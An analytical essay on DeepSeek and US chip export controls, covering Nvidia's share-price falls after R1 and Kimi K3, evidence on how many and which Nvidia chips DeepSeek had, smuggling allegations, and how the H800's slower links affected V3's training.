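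Reasoning models were another reason to expect higher demand for chips, because they get better answers by using more computation on each one. Nvidia, which had an obvious interest in this interpretation, used the argument to defend itself on the day of the crash. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported that the company called DeepSeek's work "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", the industry's name for this technique.

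### The comparison with Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models. Taboga compares the two episodes. For R1, he measures the change over one trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. For K3, he measures it over two trading days, from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

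| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI lab) | No figure | −35.1% |

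The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell most. Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two models. R1 suggested that AI needed much less computing power than people had thought. K3 did not, because Moonshot charged prices closer to those of the leading labs. Running a standard set of tests on K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors therefore learned that there was one more supplier of top models, which was worst for Chinese labs selling similar models. Alibaba also develops AI models, but it has other large businesses, and its shares hardly moved.

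Taboga warns that these returns do not measure what either release caused. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such events could have increased the falls or hidden part of them, so Taboga does not treat the figures even as upper limits on the models' effect. He also calls the exact boundaries of the two periods somewhat arbitrary.

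If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the S&P 500, the fall in the whole market explains roughly 3 percentage points of Nvidia's loss in both January 2025 and July 2026. That leaves 14 points of the first loss and less than 2 of the second. The first fall was plainly about Nvidia and its industry, while the second may have had little to do with Nvidia in particular.

The contrast among Chinese labs is weaker evidence. MiniMax and Zhipu were not publicly traded in January 2025, so nobody knows how far their shares would have fallen after R1's release. A free model that undercut every competitor might have hurt them just as badly. Taboga's explanation fits both episodes, but they differ in too many other ways to test it.

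### What happened to chip demand

Nvidia's sales did not fall after R1's release. Taboga gives Nvidia's revenue for the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026, and Nvidia reported the other figures in November 2026.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

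Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the last figure. Revenue can rise because a company charges more or because it sells more. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% over the year, so higher margins explain very little of the doubling.

The largest chip buyers plan to keep spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% of their 2024 total, and expect to spend even more in 2027. Some of this money pays for buildings, and some for chips that Nvidia does not make. Google said that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure.

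A company can expect large efficiency gains and still invest heavily, as Meta did. It told investors that it would make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. In the same quarter, it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion.

Use of AI has grown even faster than spending on it. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Traffic to the private models of the four leading American labs grew nearly fortyfold, although their share fell from 64% to 23%. Some of the increase must come from OpenRouter becoming more popular, and a token from a small model needs far less computation than one from a large model. Even so, cheap open-weight models clearly did not take away the American labs' business.

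Taboga calls this the "Jevons paradox in practice", but the figures show only that efficiency and demand rose together. Demand might have risen anyway as models became able to write software and carry out long tasks. Confirming the paradox would require knowing how many chips companies would have bought if AI had stayed expensive. The investors' inference is easier to judge. They expected sales to fall short of the forecasts, not to shrink. But the four companies' spending has nearly tripled in two years, and it is hard to believe that the forecasts of January 2025 were generally higher than that.

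Today's spending could still prove excessive. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion. If they cut back, Nvidia's sales will suffer even if AI needs as much computing power as ever. So far the constraint seems to be supply. Microsoft reduced its spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

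The behavior of well-supplied companies is the most useful evidence here about the export controls. American labs can read DeepSeek's papers and use its methods, yet they and their cloud providers still want more chips than they can get. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fairly modest runs, but its total spending on computing power kept growing about fourfold a year. If extra chips are this valuable to American companies, they are probably valuable to Chinese ones too. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time after K3's release because it could not serve them all.

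High demand therefore strengthens the case for controls that aim to limit how much AI China can develop and use. It does not resolve the objection that China may need only enough chips to reach some dangerous level of ability.

The sales record also helps show how much the controls cost Nvidia. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter while assuming no sales of data-centre computing products in China. The Chinese market, which Huang estimated at $50 billion in 2025, is only about a tenth the size of Nvidia's present annual revenue. The lost sales are still a large sum, and Huang's argument about losing programmers to a rival platform does not depend on Nvidia's total revenue.

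### What share prices can show about a policy

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn for its owners. Nvidia's depends on its worldwide sales, how much it can charge and who runs it. Export controls target the difference between what the United States and China can do with AI. That difference is connected to Nvidia's share price, but we can't infer how from the price alone.

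Investors who sold on 27 January might have expected AI companies to need fewer chips, or Nvidia to have to lower its prices. They might also have expected the US government to respond to R1 by restricting sales of the H20, which it did restrict that April. Someone who sold for that last reason didn't have to believe that chips had become less important. The falls in Dell, Oracle and Super Micro shares make the first reason more likely, but don't show how much each one contributed.

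Later falls show that a share price can be a misleading measure of chip demand. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day in October 2026 because investors were worried about its search business, even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. In November, Nvidia lost $1.16 trillion in market value over seven trading sessions, about twice the loss of January 2025, although it reported during those weeks that its revenue had doubled. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) attributed the slump mainly to Huang's short-lived resignation and the board's investigation of his conduct.

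Share prices are better at measuring what a policy costs a company. If Nvidia's shares drop when the government announces a new chip rule, and nothing else important happens that day, the fall is a fair estimate of the profits investors expect the rule to cost Nvidia. It does not measure how much the rule slows China. The investors who sold on 27 January had no special knowledge of how many chips a Chinese lab needs. They had DeepSeek's published figures and other people's opinions of them, so the crash is not independent evidence that a few chips are enough.

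## Which chips DeepSeek had and how it got them

DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, have publicly described about 12,000 Nvidia chips, all of types they could once buy legally. The most detailed outside estimate is five times as high and includes 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never sell to China without a licence. American officials have also accused DeepSeek of training a later model on banned Blackwell chips. Commentators often conflate these claims, but there is much better evidence about V3's training run than about the company's whole stock.

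### What the company has stated

DeepSeek's oldest chips are the best documented. In a 2023 interview quoted by CSIS, Liang said High-Flyer grew from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say it bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any American restriction. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many by mid-2022. DeepSeek's engineers described a cluster of 10,000 A100s in a technical paper in August 2024, and the company's critics in Congress accept the number.

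DeepSeek said it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, but not who sold the chips or when they were bought. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China only until October 2023, so a lawful purchase must date from that year. High-Flyer may have been the buyer, since DeepSeek was founded only five months before the cutoff.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published its figures for R1 and acknowledged that it also owned A100s, which it had used for the early trials. It reported using 512 H800s for R1 itself, a quarter of the V3 cluster, so by this account R1 needed no chips beyond those the company had already described.

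DeepSeek probably had more than 12,000 chips. Its job advertisements promised recruits unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. Recruiters exaggerate, but they probably wouldn't have advertised tens of thousands if the company had only 12,000.

DeepSeek's silence about H100s is weak evidence about whether it had any. As CSIS points out, saying that it had trained on them in China would have meant admitting that it broke US law, so DeepSeek had good reason not to mention any it had.

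### The two claims of 50,000 chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI labs, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. About a week later, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, but warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s, because the Hopper generation also includes the H800 and the much weaker H20.

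The table shows how much difference that makes. The chip counts are SemiAnalysis's, as CSIS lists them. The third column converts them into H100s by processing power, counting an A100 as a third of an H100 and an H20 as 1/6.7 of one, the ratio Lin and Heim gave.

| Chip | Estimated number | Equivalent in H100s | Legal to sell to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,300 | Until August 2022 |
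| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | At the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,800 | |

The 50,000 Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate have about as much computing power as 24,500 H100s, roughly half of what Wang claimed DeepSeek had. All the chips in Wang's claim were of a type that Nvidia could not legally ship to China, compared with a fifth of those in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

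Wang said the figure was his understanding and provided no documents. The matching numbers suggest that he had heard a version of the Hopper estimate that left out the types of chip, though that is a guess. DeepSeek had trouble serving new users after R1's release, which fits the lower estimate slightly better, unless cyberattacks were the cause, as the company said. But American labs with many more chips also run short of computing capacity.

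SemiAnalysis's estimate is more credible than Wang's because the firm specialises in the chip industry and gave a breakdown. But CSIS describes SemiAnalysis's sources as anonymous people in the industry, so outsiders cannot check the numbers, and the figures are too round to be a count. SemiAnalysis also mentioned orders for many more H20s, so some of the 30,000 may not yet have arrived.

SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" these chips, which were shared with High-Flyer and kept in several places. That wording leaves unclear whether the two companies owned the H100s and whether the chips were in China. Chinese companies could legally rent H100s in foreign data centres throughout this period, so even if SemiAnalysis had the number exactly right, it would not establish that anyone broke the law.

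### The first official accusations

In April 2025, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China and its senior Democrat published a report on DeepSeek. Their press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), put the number of Nvidia chips DeepSeek had at over 60,000 and alleged that they "may have been obtained in circumvention of U.S. export controls". The committee added SemiAnalysis's figures for A100s and Hopper chips, so the total is not an independent count, although people have sometimes cited it as one.

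The committee also stressed that tens of thousands of the chips were restricted when it wrote. By then the restrictions covered the A100 and the H800, but High-Flyer could have bought both legally before the rules changed. Washington imposed a licence requirement on the H20 that same month. Of the chips on SemiAnalysis's list, only the H100s raise an obvious legal question. The committee criticised Nvidia for designing chips to fit just under the American limits, although this was legal.

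Part of the suspicion came from Nvidia's accounts. CSIS reported that customers with billing addresses in Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its most recent financial year, but shipments to Singapore accounted for only 2%. Nvidia replied that a billing address does not show where the goods go, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. That is true, and many international companies handle invoices in Singapore, but it also means the accounts cannot show where the chips ended up.

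Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, and local media linked the case to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The committee described the charges as being about illegal exports to DeepSeek, but the fraud charges and local media reports are not enough to support that description.

In June 2025, a senior State Department official made the accusation more directly, speaking anonymously to Reuters in a story that NDTV ran as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls, and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there. The rules generally allowed such remote access. The official would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls, and gave no details of the shell companies.

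Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had acquired H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. The sources' account contradicts Wang's claim and is compatible with SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000. It may not be independent, however, because anonymous sources in a small industry may have heard the same estimate.

DeepSeek and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not answer Reuters' questions about DeepSeek's chips. An Nvidia spokesman said that, according to Nvidia's review, "DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100".

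Nvidia's reply is good evidence that DeepSeek had H800s, but much weaker evidence that it had no other chips. Nvidia had some first-hand knowledge if the House Select Committee on the CCP is right that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek with V3. The committee's chairman acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian lab at the time and was on no US blacklist. But Nvidia also had a strong interest in finding that its products had gone where the law allowed, and a lab with smuggled H100s would have been very unlikely to show them to Nvidia's staff.

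### Blackwell chips and the later models

Accusations about DeepSeek's later models involve a different chip, Nvidia's Blackwell. Nvidia has never had general permission to sell Blackwells to China, so any that DeepSeek has cannot be stock from before a ban. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg Law's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), intermediaries allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited until companies that make server equipment had inspected them, then took the installations apart and shipped them to China.

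In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) presented this as the first US government confirmation. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not say whether the account was true.

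The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model, which was presumably V4. Will DePue later found the traces of Blackwell chips in V4's published weights, so if DeepSeek did try to remove such signs, it missed some. DePue's method doesn't rely on informants, and anyone with the weights can repeat it, so the use of Blackwells for V4 is the best-supported allegation about restricted chips.

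Whether the controls were breached depends on where the chips were, which cannot be determined from the weights. The only evidence that they were in China is the word of the official and The Information's sources. The official may have intelligence that the government cannot publish, but the claim could also be useful to both supporters and opponents of selling H200s to China. Trump had agreed in December to let Chinese firms buy them, but shipments were stalled over the conditions attached, and the administration had not said whether DeepSeek could buy any.

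Reuters quoted two former Biden administration officials who drew different lessons from DeepSeek's reported use of smuggled Blackwell chips. Chris McGuire argued that companies willing to break the controls could not be trusted to follow American conditions on military use. Saif Khan thought that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a massive shortage of Chinese AI chips, which sales of the H200 would relieve. Khan's inference is fairly sound even if DeepSeek rented the chips abroad, since a lab with enough good chips at home would have little reason to do so.

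### Smuggling cases and Huang's testimony

Smugglers could have supplied DeepSeek, whether or not they did. According to CSIS, journalists from The Information had found eight networks dealing in H100s by mid-2024, each of which gave evidence of sales to China worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines before an inspection. DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, so the timing does not rule out smuggled H100s.

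Prosecutors have since described larger schemes. In March 2026, they charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) recounts their allegation that the group used fake equipment to deceive an inspector. The alleged sum exceeds SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate for all the servers DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the October arrest of a California technology company owner over another $300 million worth of servers.

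In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips, and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. Each server normally holds eight chips, so the case involves about 1,040 chips. Each chip is more than twice as fast as an H800, so together they would have roughly the processing power of the cluster that trained V3.

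These are accusations, and the reported details concern Chinese customers in general. Those details show that a supply on the necessary scale probably existed, which makes the claims about DeepSeek more plausible but does not confirm them. The same applies to the rack of Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell equipment found in a data centre in China in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

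A week later, on 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling had occurred. He and the company had maintained for years that nobody was diverting its best chips to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was his first public admission of smuggling.

In 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, learned that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, was diverting them to China. Nvidia's inspectors later thought Megaspeed did not want them to see some of the equipment in its data centres, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public with earlier assurances that there was no evidence of diversion. According to Mollman,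 Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and said it could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain. Nvidia has since developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips.

The testimony does not establish where DeepSeek got its chips, but it gives reason to rely less on Nvidia's June 2025 denial. That month, Nvidia was still telling the public that it had found no diversion, yet it cut off a customer because of what inspectors had been unable to see. Nvidia may well have believed its statement about DeepSeek, but by Huang's own account it could lose track of its chips after selling them.

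### Did DeepSeek train V3 on H800s?

DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s is credible, but some of the evidence usually cited for it is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI calculated that this many H800s could do the work in the stated time, but an H100 has the same processing power, so the calculation works equally well for H100s. DePue's finding that V3 shows traces of Hopper chips doesn't distinguish between the two either, because both are Hopper chips. Researchers at American universities reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's papers, which confirms that the methods work but not which chips DeepSeek used.

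The useful evidence of which chips DeepSeek had is in its engineering. The industry analyst Ben Thompson observed that many of DeepSeek's methods are ideal for chips with slow links, and slower links are the only important disadvantage of an H800 compared with an H100. Engineers with a cluster of H100s would have had little reason to develop these methods. CSIS concludes that DeepSeek must have had many H800s and that a model as good as V3 can be trained on them alone. DeepSeek could in theory have written its software for H800s and then done the final training run on H100s, but a lab that already had the H800s would not have needed to.

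Nvidia's public statement and internal records also describe H800s, though the records add only a little evidence. All this evidence together makes it very probable that DeepSeek used H800s for V3.

It is less certain which chips DeepSeek used to train R1. The training methods adapted to slow links between chips were used for V3, and DeepSeek could have run the later stages that produced R1 on any Hopper chips it had. But DeepSeek says it used 512 H800s, few enough that it would not have needed a hidden supply, and nobody has backed the Chinese media reports of H100s with published evidence that outsiders can check.

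### What each possibility would mean for the controls

Suppose first that everything DeepSeek used up to R1 was lawful: High-Flyer bought the A100s before the controls, it or DeepSeek bought the H800s while they were legal, Nvidia sold the H20s openly, and any H100s were rented abroad. In that case, V3 and R1 show what a good team could do with the chips American rules permitted. That would support Allen, Lin and Heim, who blamed the rules themselves. It would not be evidence that enforcement failed, unless IFP is right that the H800 cluster broke the separate rule on supercomputers.

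DeepSeek would also have had plenty of computing power in this case. With 10,000 H800s, it could have completed V3's 2.788 million GPU hours in about twelve days, leaving a lot of time for the experiments that the reported cost excludes. This weakens the claim that extreme scarcity forced DeepSeek to innovate.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is also consistent with the H100s being in China illegally and the rest of the stock being legal. The H100s would make up a sixth of the chips but 36% of the processing power. DeepSeek would not have needed them for the final training run of either V3 or R1, but it could have used them to speed up its research or serve its users.

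With perfect enforcement, DeepSeek would have had no H100s, and its computing power would have been equivalent to 17,800 H100s instead of 27,800. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of four to six each year, they would make up for that loss in three to four months. This rough calculation treats all the chips as interchangeable and ignores everything else that limits a lab. Even so, it suggests that smuggling mattered to DeepSeek but was not the main reason for its success, and that stopping it would have delayed the company by months.

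If Wang was right, DeepSeek depended mostly on smuggled chips. R1 would then be a striking failure of enforcement, but it would not show that Chinese labs can manage without the best American hardware. Villasenor's claim that scarcity drove DeepSeek's inventions would also be wrong, since a company with 50,000 H100s was hardly short of chips by the standards of 2024. This is the least likely of the three accounts, because it rests on one unsupported remark, SemiAnalysis and Reuters' sources contradict it, and it doesn't explain why DeepSeek worked on coping with slow links between chips.

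Whether the November 2026 rule would have affected V4 depends on where DeepSeek used its Blackwells. The rule addresses renting chips abroad, but it would not have stopped the company from using smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia.

A single lab is also the hardest target for enforcement. V3's 2,048 chips would fit in 256 servers, which a smuggler can move in a few shipments. Amodei conceded this, but assumed that buyers would struggle to hide purchases of $10 billion. That assumption now looks doubtful. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimated that restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so that much power would run about 150,000 servers. At $200,000 each, they would cost $30 billion. Many buyers shared that total, and counting newer chips would change it, but it is unlikely to fall below $10 billion.

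## Whether slower chip-to-chip links held DeepSeek back

DeepSeek very probably trained V3 on H800s, which have the H100's processing power but less than half its link speed. V3 is therefore a good test of how much the US limit on link speed achieved, and DeepSeek published enough detail to assess this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the main methods. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by the company's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), explains how the hardware influenced the model's design.

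### How the H800 passed the 2022 test

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The processing score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The link speed was the total for all data entering and leaving the chip, except traffic to its memory.

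The H800 has a processing score of about 15,800, the same as the H100's and more than three times the processing limit. Nvidia reduced the speed of its NVLink connections, which join the GPUs inside one server, from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. The rule counted every input and output, so adding the chip's connection to the rest of the server, about 128 GB/s, brings the total to 528 GB/s, still under the limit for connection speed. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but not for training language models.

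The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in October 2023 that some chips its first rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new rule removed link speed as a criterion, as the National Law Review noted, so reaching a processing score of 4,800, now called total processing performance, was enough by itself to require a licence. The H800 therefore required one.

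The bureau also added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined several smaller chips to match one restricted chip. A data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Somewhat weaker chips could go to China if the seller notified the bureau first and it did not object within 25 days. This notification requirement applied to chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

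Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below these limits, with a score of about 2,360 and a density of about 2.9. Because the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give it the same 900 GB/s connections as the H100.

| Chip | Processing score | NVLink speed (GB/s, both directions) | Covered by the October 2022 test? | Covered by the October 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
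| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,360 | 900 | No | No |

### Why V3 sends so much data between chips

V3 passes each token through 61 layers in turn. In 58 of them, it routes the token to 8 of 256 sub-networks, called experts, and to one more expert that processes every token. A single GPU cannot hold all the experts, so DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 over 64 GPUs in eight servers. At each of those 58 layers, the GPUs therefore have to send a token's data to wherever its chosen experts are, then collect the results.

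Epoch AI estimated how much data this involves. At each layer, 7,168 numbers represent a token, and each number takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. Sending them to eight experts in 58 layers, for all 14.8 trillion training tokens, takes

2 × 7,168 × 8 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10^20 bytes.

GPUs in different servers exchange data over InfiniBand, a network that is slower than NVLink. Epoch AI assumed that each of DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs could receive 50 GB/s this way. If all the traffic went over InfiniBand, it would take

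10^20 bytes ÷ (2,048 × 50 GB/s) ≈ 980,000 seconds,

or 11 days and 7 hours. That covers only the outward journey to the experts. The results also have to come back, and training then repeats both journeys in reverse to work out how to adjust the weights. Four journeys of equal size would take about 45 days, while the whole of V3's pre-training took 54. Epoch AI thought that the full communication time could easily exceed the length of the run.

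### How DeepSeek reduced the traffic

DeepSeek saved network time mainly by restricting which experts a token could use. If sending a token to another server takes time *t*, sending it to eight experts in eight different servers takes 8*t*. But if two experts are in the same server, the token only has to cross InfiniBand once to reach that server, and NVLink can then pass it to both GPUs. DeepSeek made V3 choose each token's experts from at most four servers, which cut the network time to 4*t* or less.

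The engineers also sent tokens to the experts at 8-bit precision, which halved the data on the outward journey. They kept the returning results at 16 bits because accuracy mattered more there. Applying both changes to Epoch AI's estimate cuts each outward journey from about 11 days to under 3, and each return journey to under 6. All four journeys would then take about 17 days, or 21 at the 40 GB/s that Zhao and colleagues considered realistic.

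DeepSeek reported that communication still took about as long as computation, so chips that did one and then the other would have been idle for roughly half the time. To avoid this, it used a scheduling method called DualPipe.

DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages and assigned each stage to a different group of GPUs. Each batch of text passes forward through the stages to produce predictions, then backward to work out the corrections. DualPipe pairs a batch going forward with another going backward, so that the chips compute for one while they send and receive data for the other. It also feeds in batches at both the first and last stages, which reduces the time that stages spend waiting. This requires the chips to store two copies of the model's parameters, but it took little extra memory because DeepSeek had spread the experts over so many GPUs.

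DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to managing communication between chips. These units passed data from InfiniBand to NVLink, combined the experts' results and converted numbers between formats. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to keep this work from interfering with the other units. They also asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for communication, since the parts of the assigned units designed for AI arithmetic were idle.

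DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each layer's arithmetic among several chips. This method requires the chips to combine their partial results at every layer, usually over NVLink, the connection Nvidia had slowed. Epoch AI estimated the usable speed for this kind of exchange at around 100 GB/s on an H800 and 225 GB/s on an H100.

Tensor parallelism also spreads a model's memory needs over more chips. Without it, DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. Its software recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, kept others at 8-bit precision, and moved a running average of the weights to the servers' ordinary memory.

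### How fully DeepSeek used its chips

One way to judge whether the links held DeepSeek back is to measure the arithmetic its chips did as a share of what they could have done at top speed. For the same training run, Epoch AI estimated this share at 23%, while Zhao and colleagues reported 39% or 44%. The figures differ only in what is counted.

Epoch AI's figure for the H800's top speed is for the version that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. Zhao and colleagues reported that the cluster used the SXM version, which mounts on the server's main board and is about a third faster. Correcting for this lowers Epoch AI's estimate to 17%.

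Epoch AI also counted only the operations that involve the model's parameters, about 222 billion per token. V3 performs further operations in its attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues put the total at about 250 billion, which raises the figure to 19.5%.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the choice of top speed. Zhao and colleagues divided by the chip's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed, so their percentage is twice what the 8-bit speed would give.

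| Method of calculation | Operations per token | Top speed of each chip (operations per second) | Share of top speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 222 billion | 1.5 × 10^15 (PCIe, 8-bit) | 23% |
| Corrected for the SXM version | 222 billion | 2.0 × 10^15 (SXM, 8-bit) | 17% |
| With attention included | 250 billion | 2.0 × 10^15 (SXM, 8-bit) | 19.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' lower figure | 250 billion | 1.0 × 10^15 (SXM, 16-bit) | 39% |

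Their higher figure, 44%, also counts attention between each token and the later ones, which the model does not need.

V3 did most of its arithmetic at 8 bits but some at higher precision, so none of these percentages is definitive. The useful work per chip is less ambiguous. Each of DeepSeek's H800s performed about 385 trillion operations a second. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, using H100s with full-speed links. Each H100 performed about 330 trillion operations a second, based on Zhao and colleagues' figure of 2,448 billion operations per token and Meta's 30.84 million GPU hours.

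DeepSeek therefore got slightly more work than Meta out of each chip-hour, despite slower links. The comparison favours DeepSeek, because Meta used 16-bit arithmetic and had to coordinate many more chips. Meta reached about a third of its chips' top speed at the precision it mainly used, while DeepSeek reached about a fifth. Still, the H800's links clearly did not prevent efficient training.

### What the slower links cost

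The export rules had slowed only NVLink. DeepSeek's servers each had eight InfiniBand cards running at 400 gigabits a second, the same as Nvidia's standard H100 servers, so DeepSeek was at no disadvantage on InfiniBand, the slower of the two networks. Zhao and colleagues describe the cards as compensation for the weaker NVLink, but the cards gave DeepSeek no advantage over an H100 owner.

InfiniBand also limited traffic to V3's experts more than NVLink did. DeepSeek's engineers measured about 160 GB/s in one direction over NVLink, of a possible 200. At that speed, NVLink could deliver a token to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand took to deliver one copy to the server. Each token goes to eight experts on up to four servers, or about two per server, so NVLink usually had capacity to spare. An H100's NVLink would have finished its part sooner, but InfiniBand would still have limited the overall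 speed.

Faster NVLink would have given DeepSeek more freedom in designing the model. On the H800, DeepSeek could have increased the number of experts per token from 8 to 13 without adding to communication time. By the same reasoning, it could have used nearly 30 with an H100's links. We don't know whether that would have produced a better model, since using more experts per token also requires more arithmetic.

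Adding up the losses that faster links might have avoided gives a rough upper limit on how much the slower links held back training. If all 20 communication units on each chip had been free for arithmetic, the computation could have run up to 18% faster. The chips also spent 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step waiting for work from another stage. Faster links might have made tensor parallelism worthwhile, allowing DeepSeek to divide the model into fewer stages and avoid some of that waiting.

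If DeepSeek had recovered all of both losses, pre-training would have taken about 41 days instead of 54, saving roughly 640,000 GPU hours, or $1.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. But training the same model on H100s would also have required processing units to manage InfiniBand traffic, and dividing a model into stages always causes some waiting. The slower links therefore probably added far less than 13 days, perhaps only a few. This estimate excludes the engineers' time, which DeepSeek has not disclosed and which may have been the larger expense.

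The slower links would have lengthened training more for a very large model without experts. Developers of such models commonly use tensor parallelism, and the exchanges between chips that it requires take 2.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s. If a lab spent 10% of its training time on these exchanges with H100s, and could not overlap them with computation, switching to H800s would lengthen the run by about 12%, which would be inconvenient but would not prevent the lab from training a leading model.

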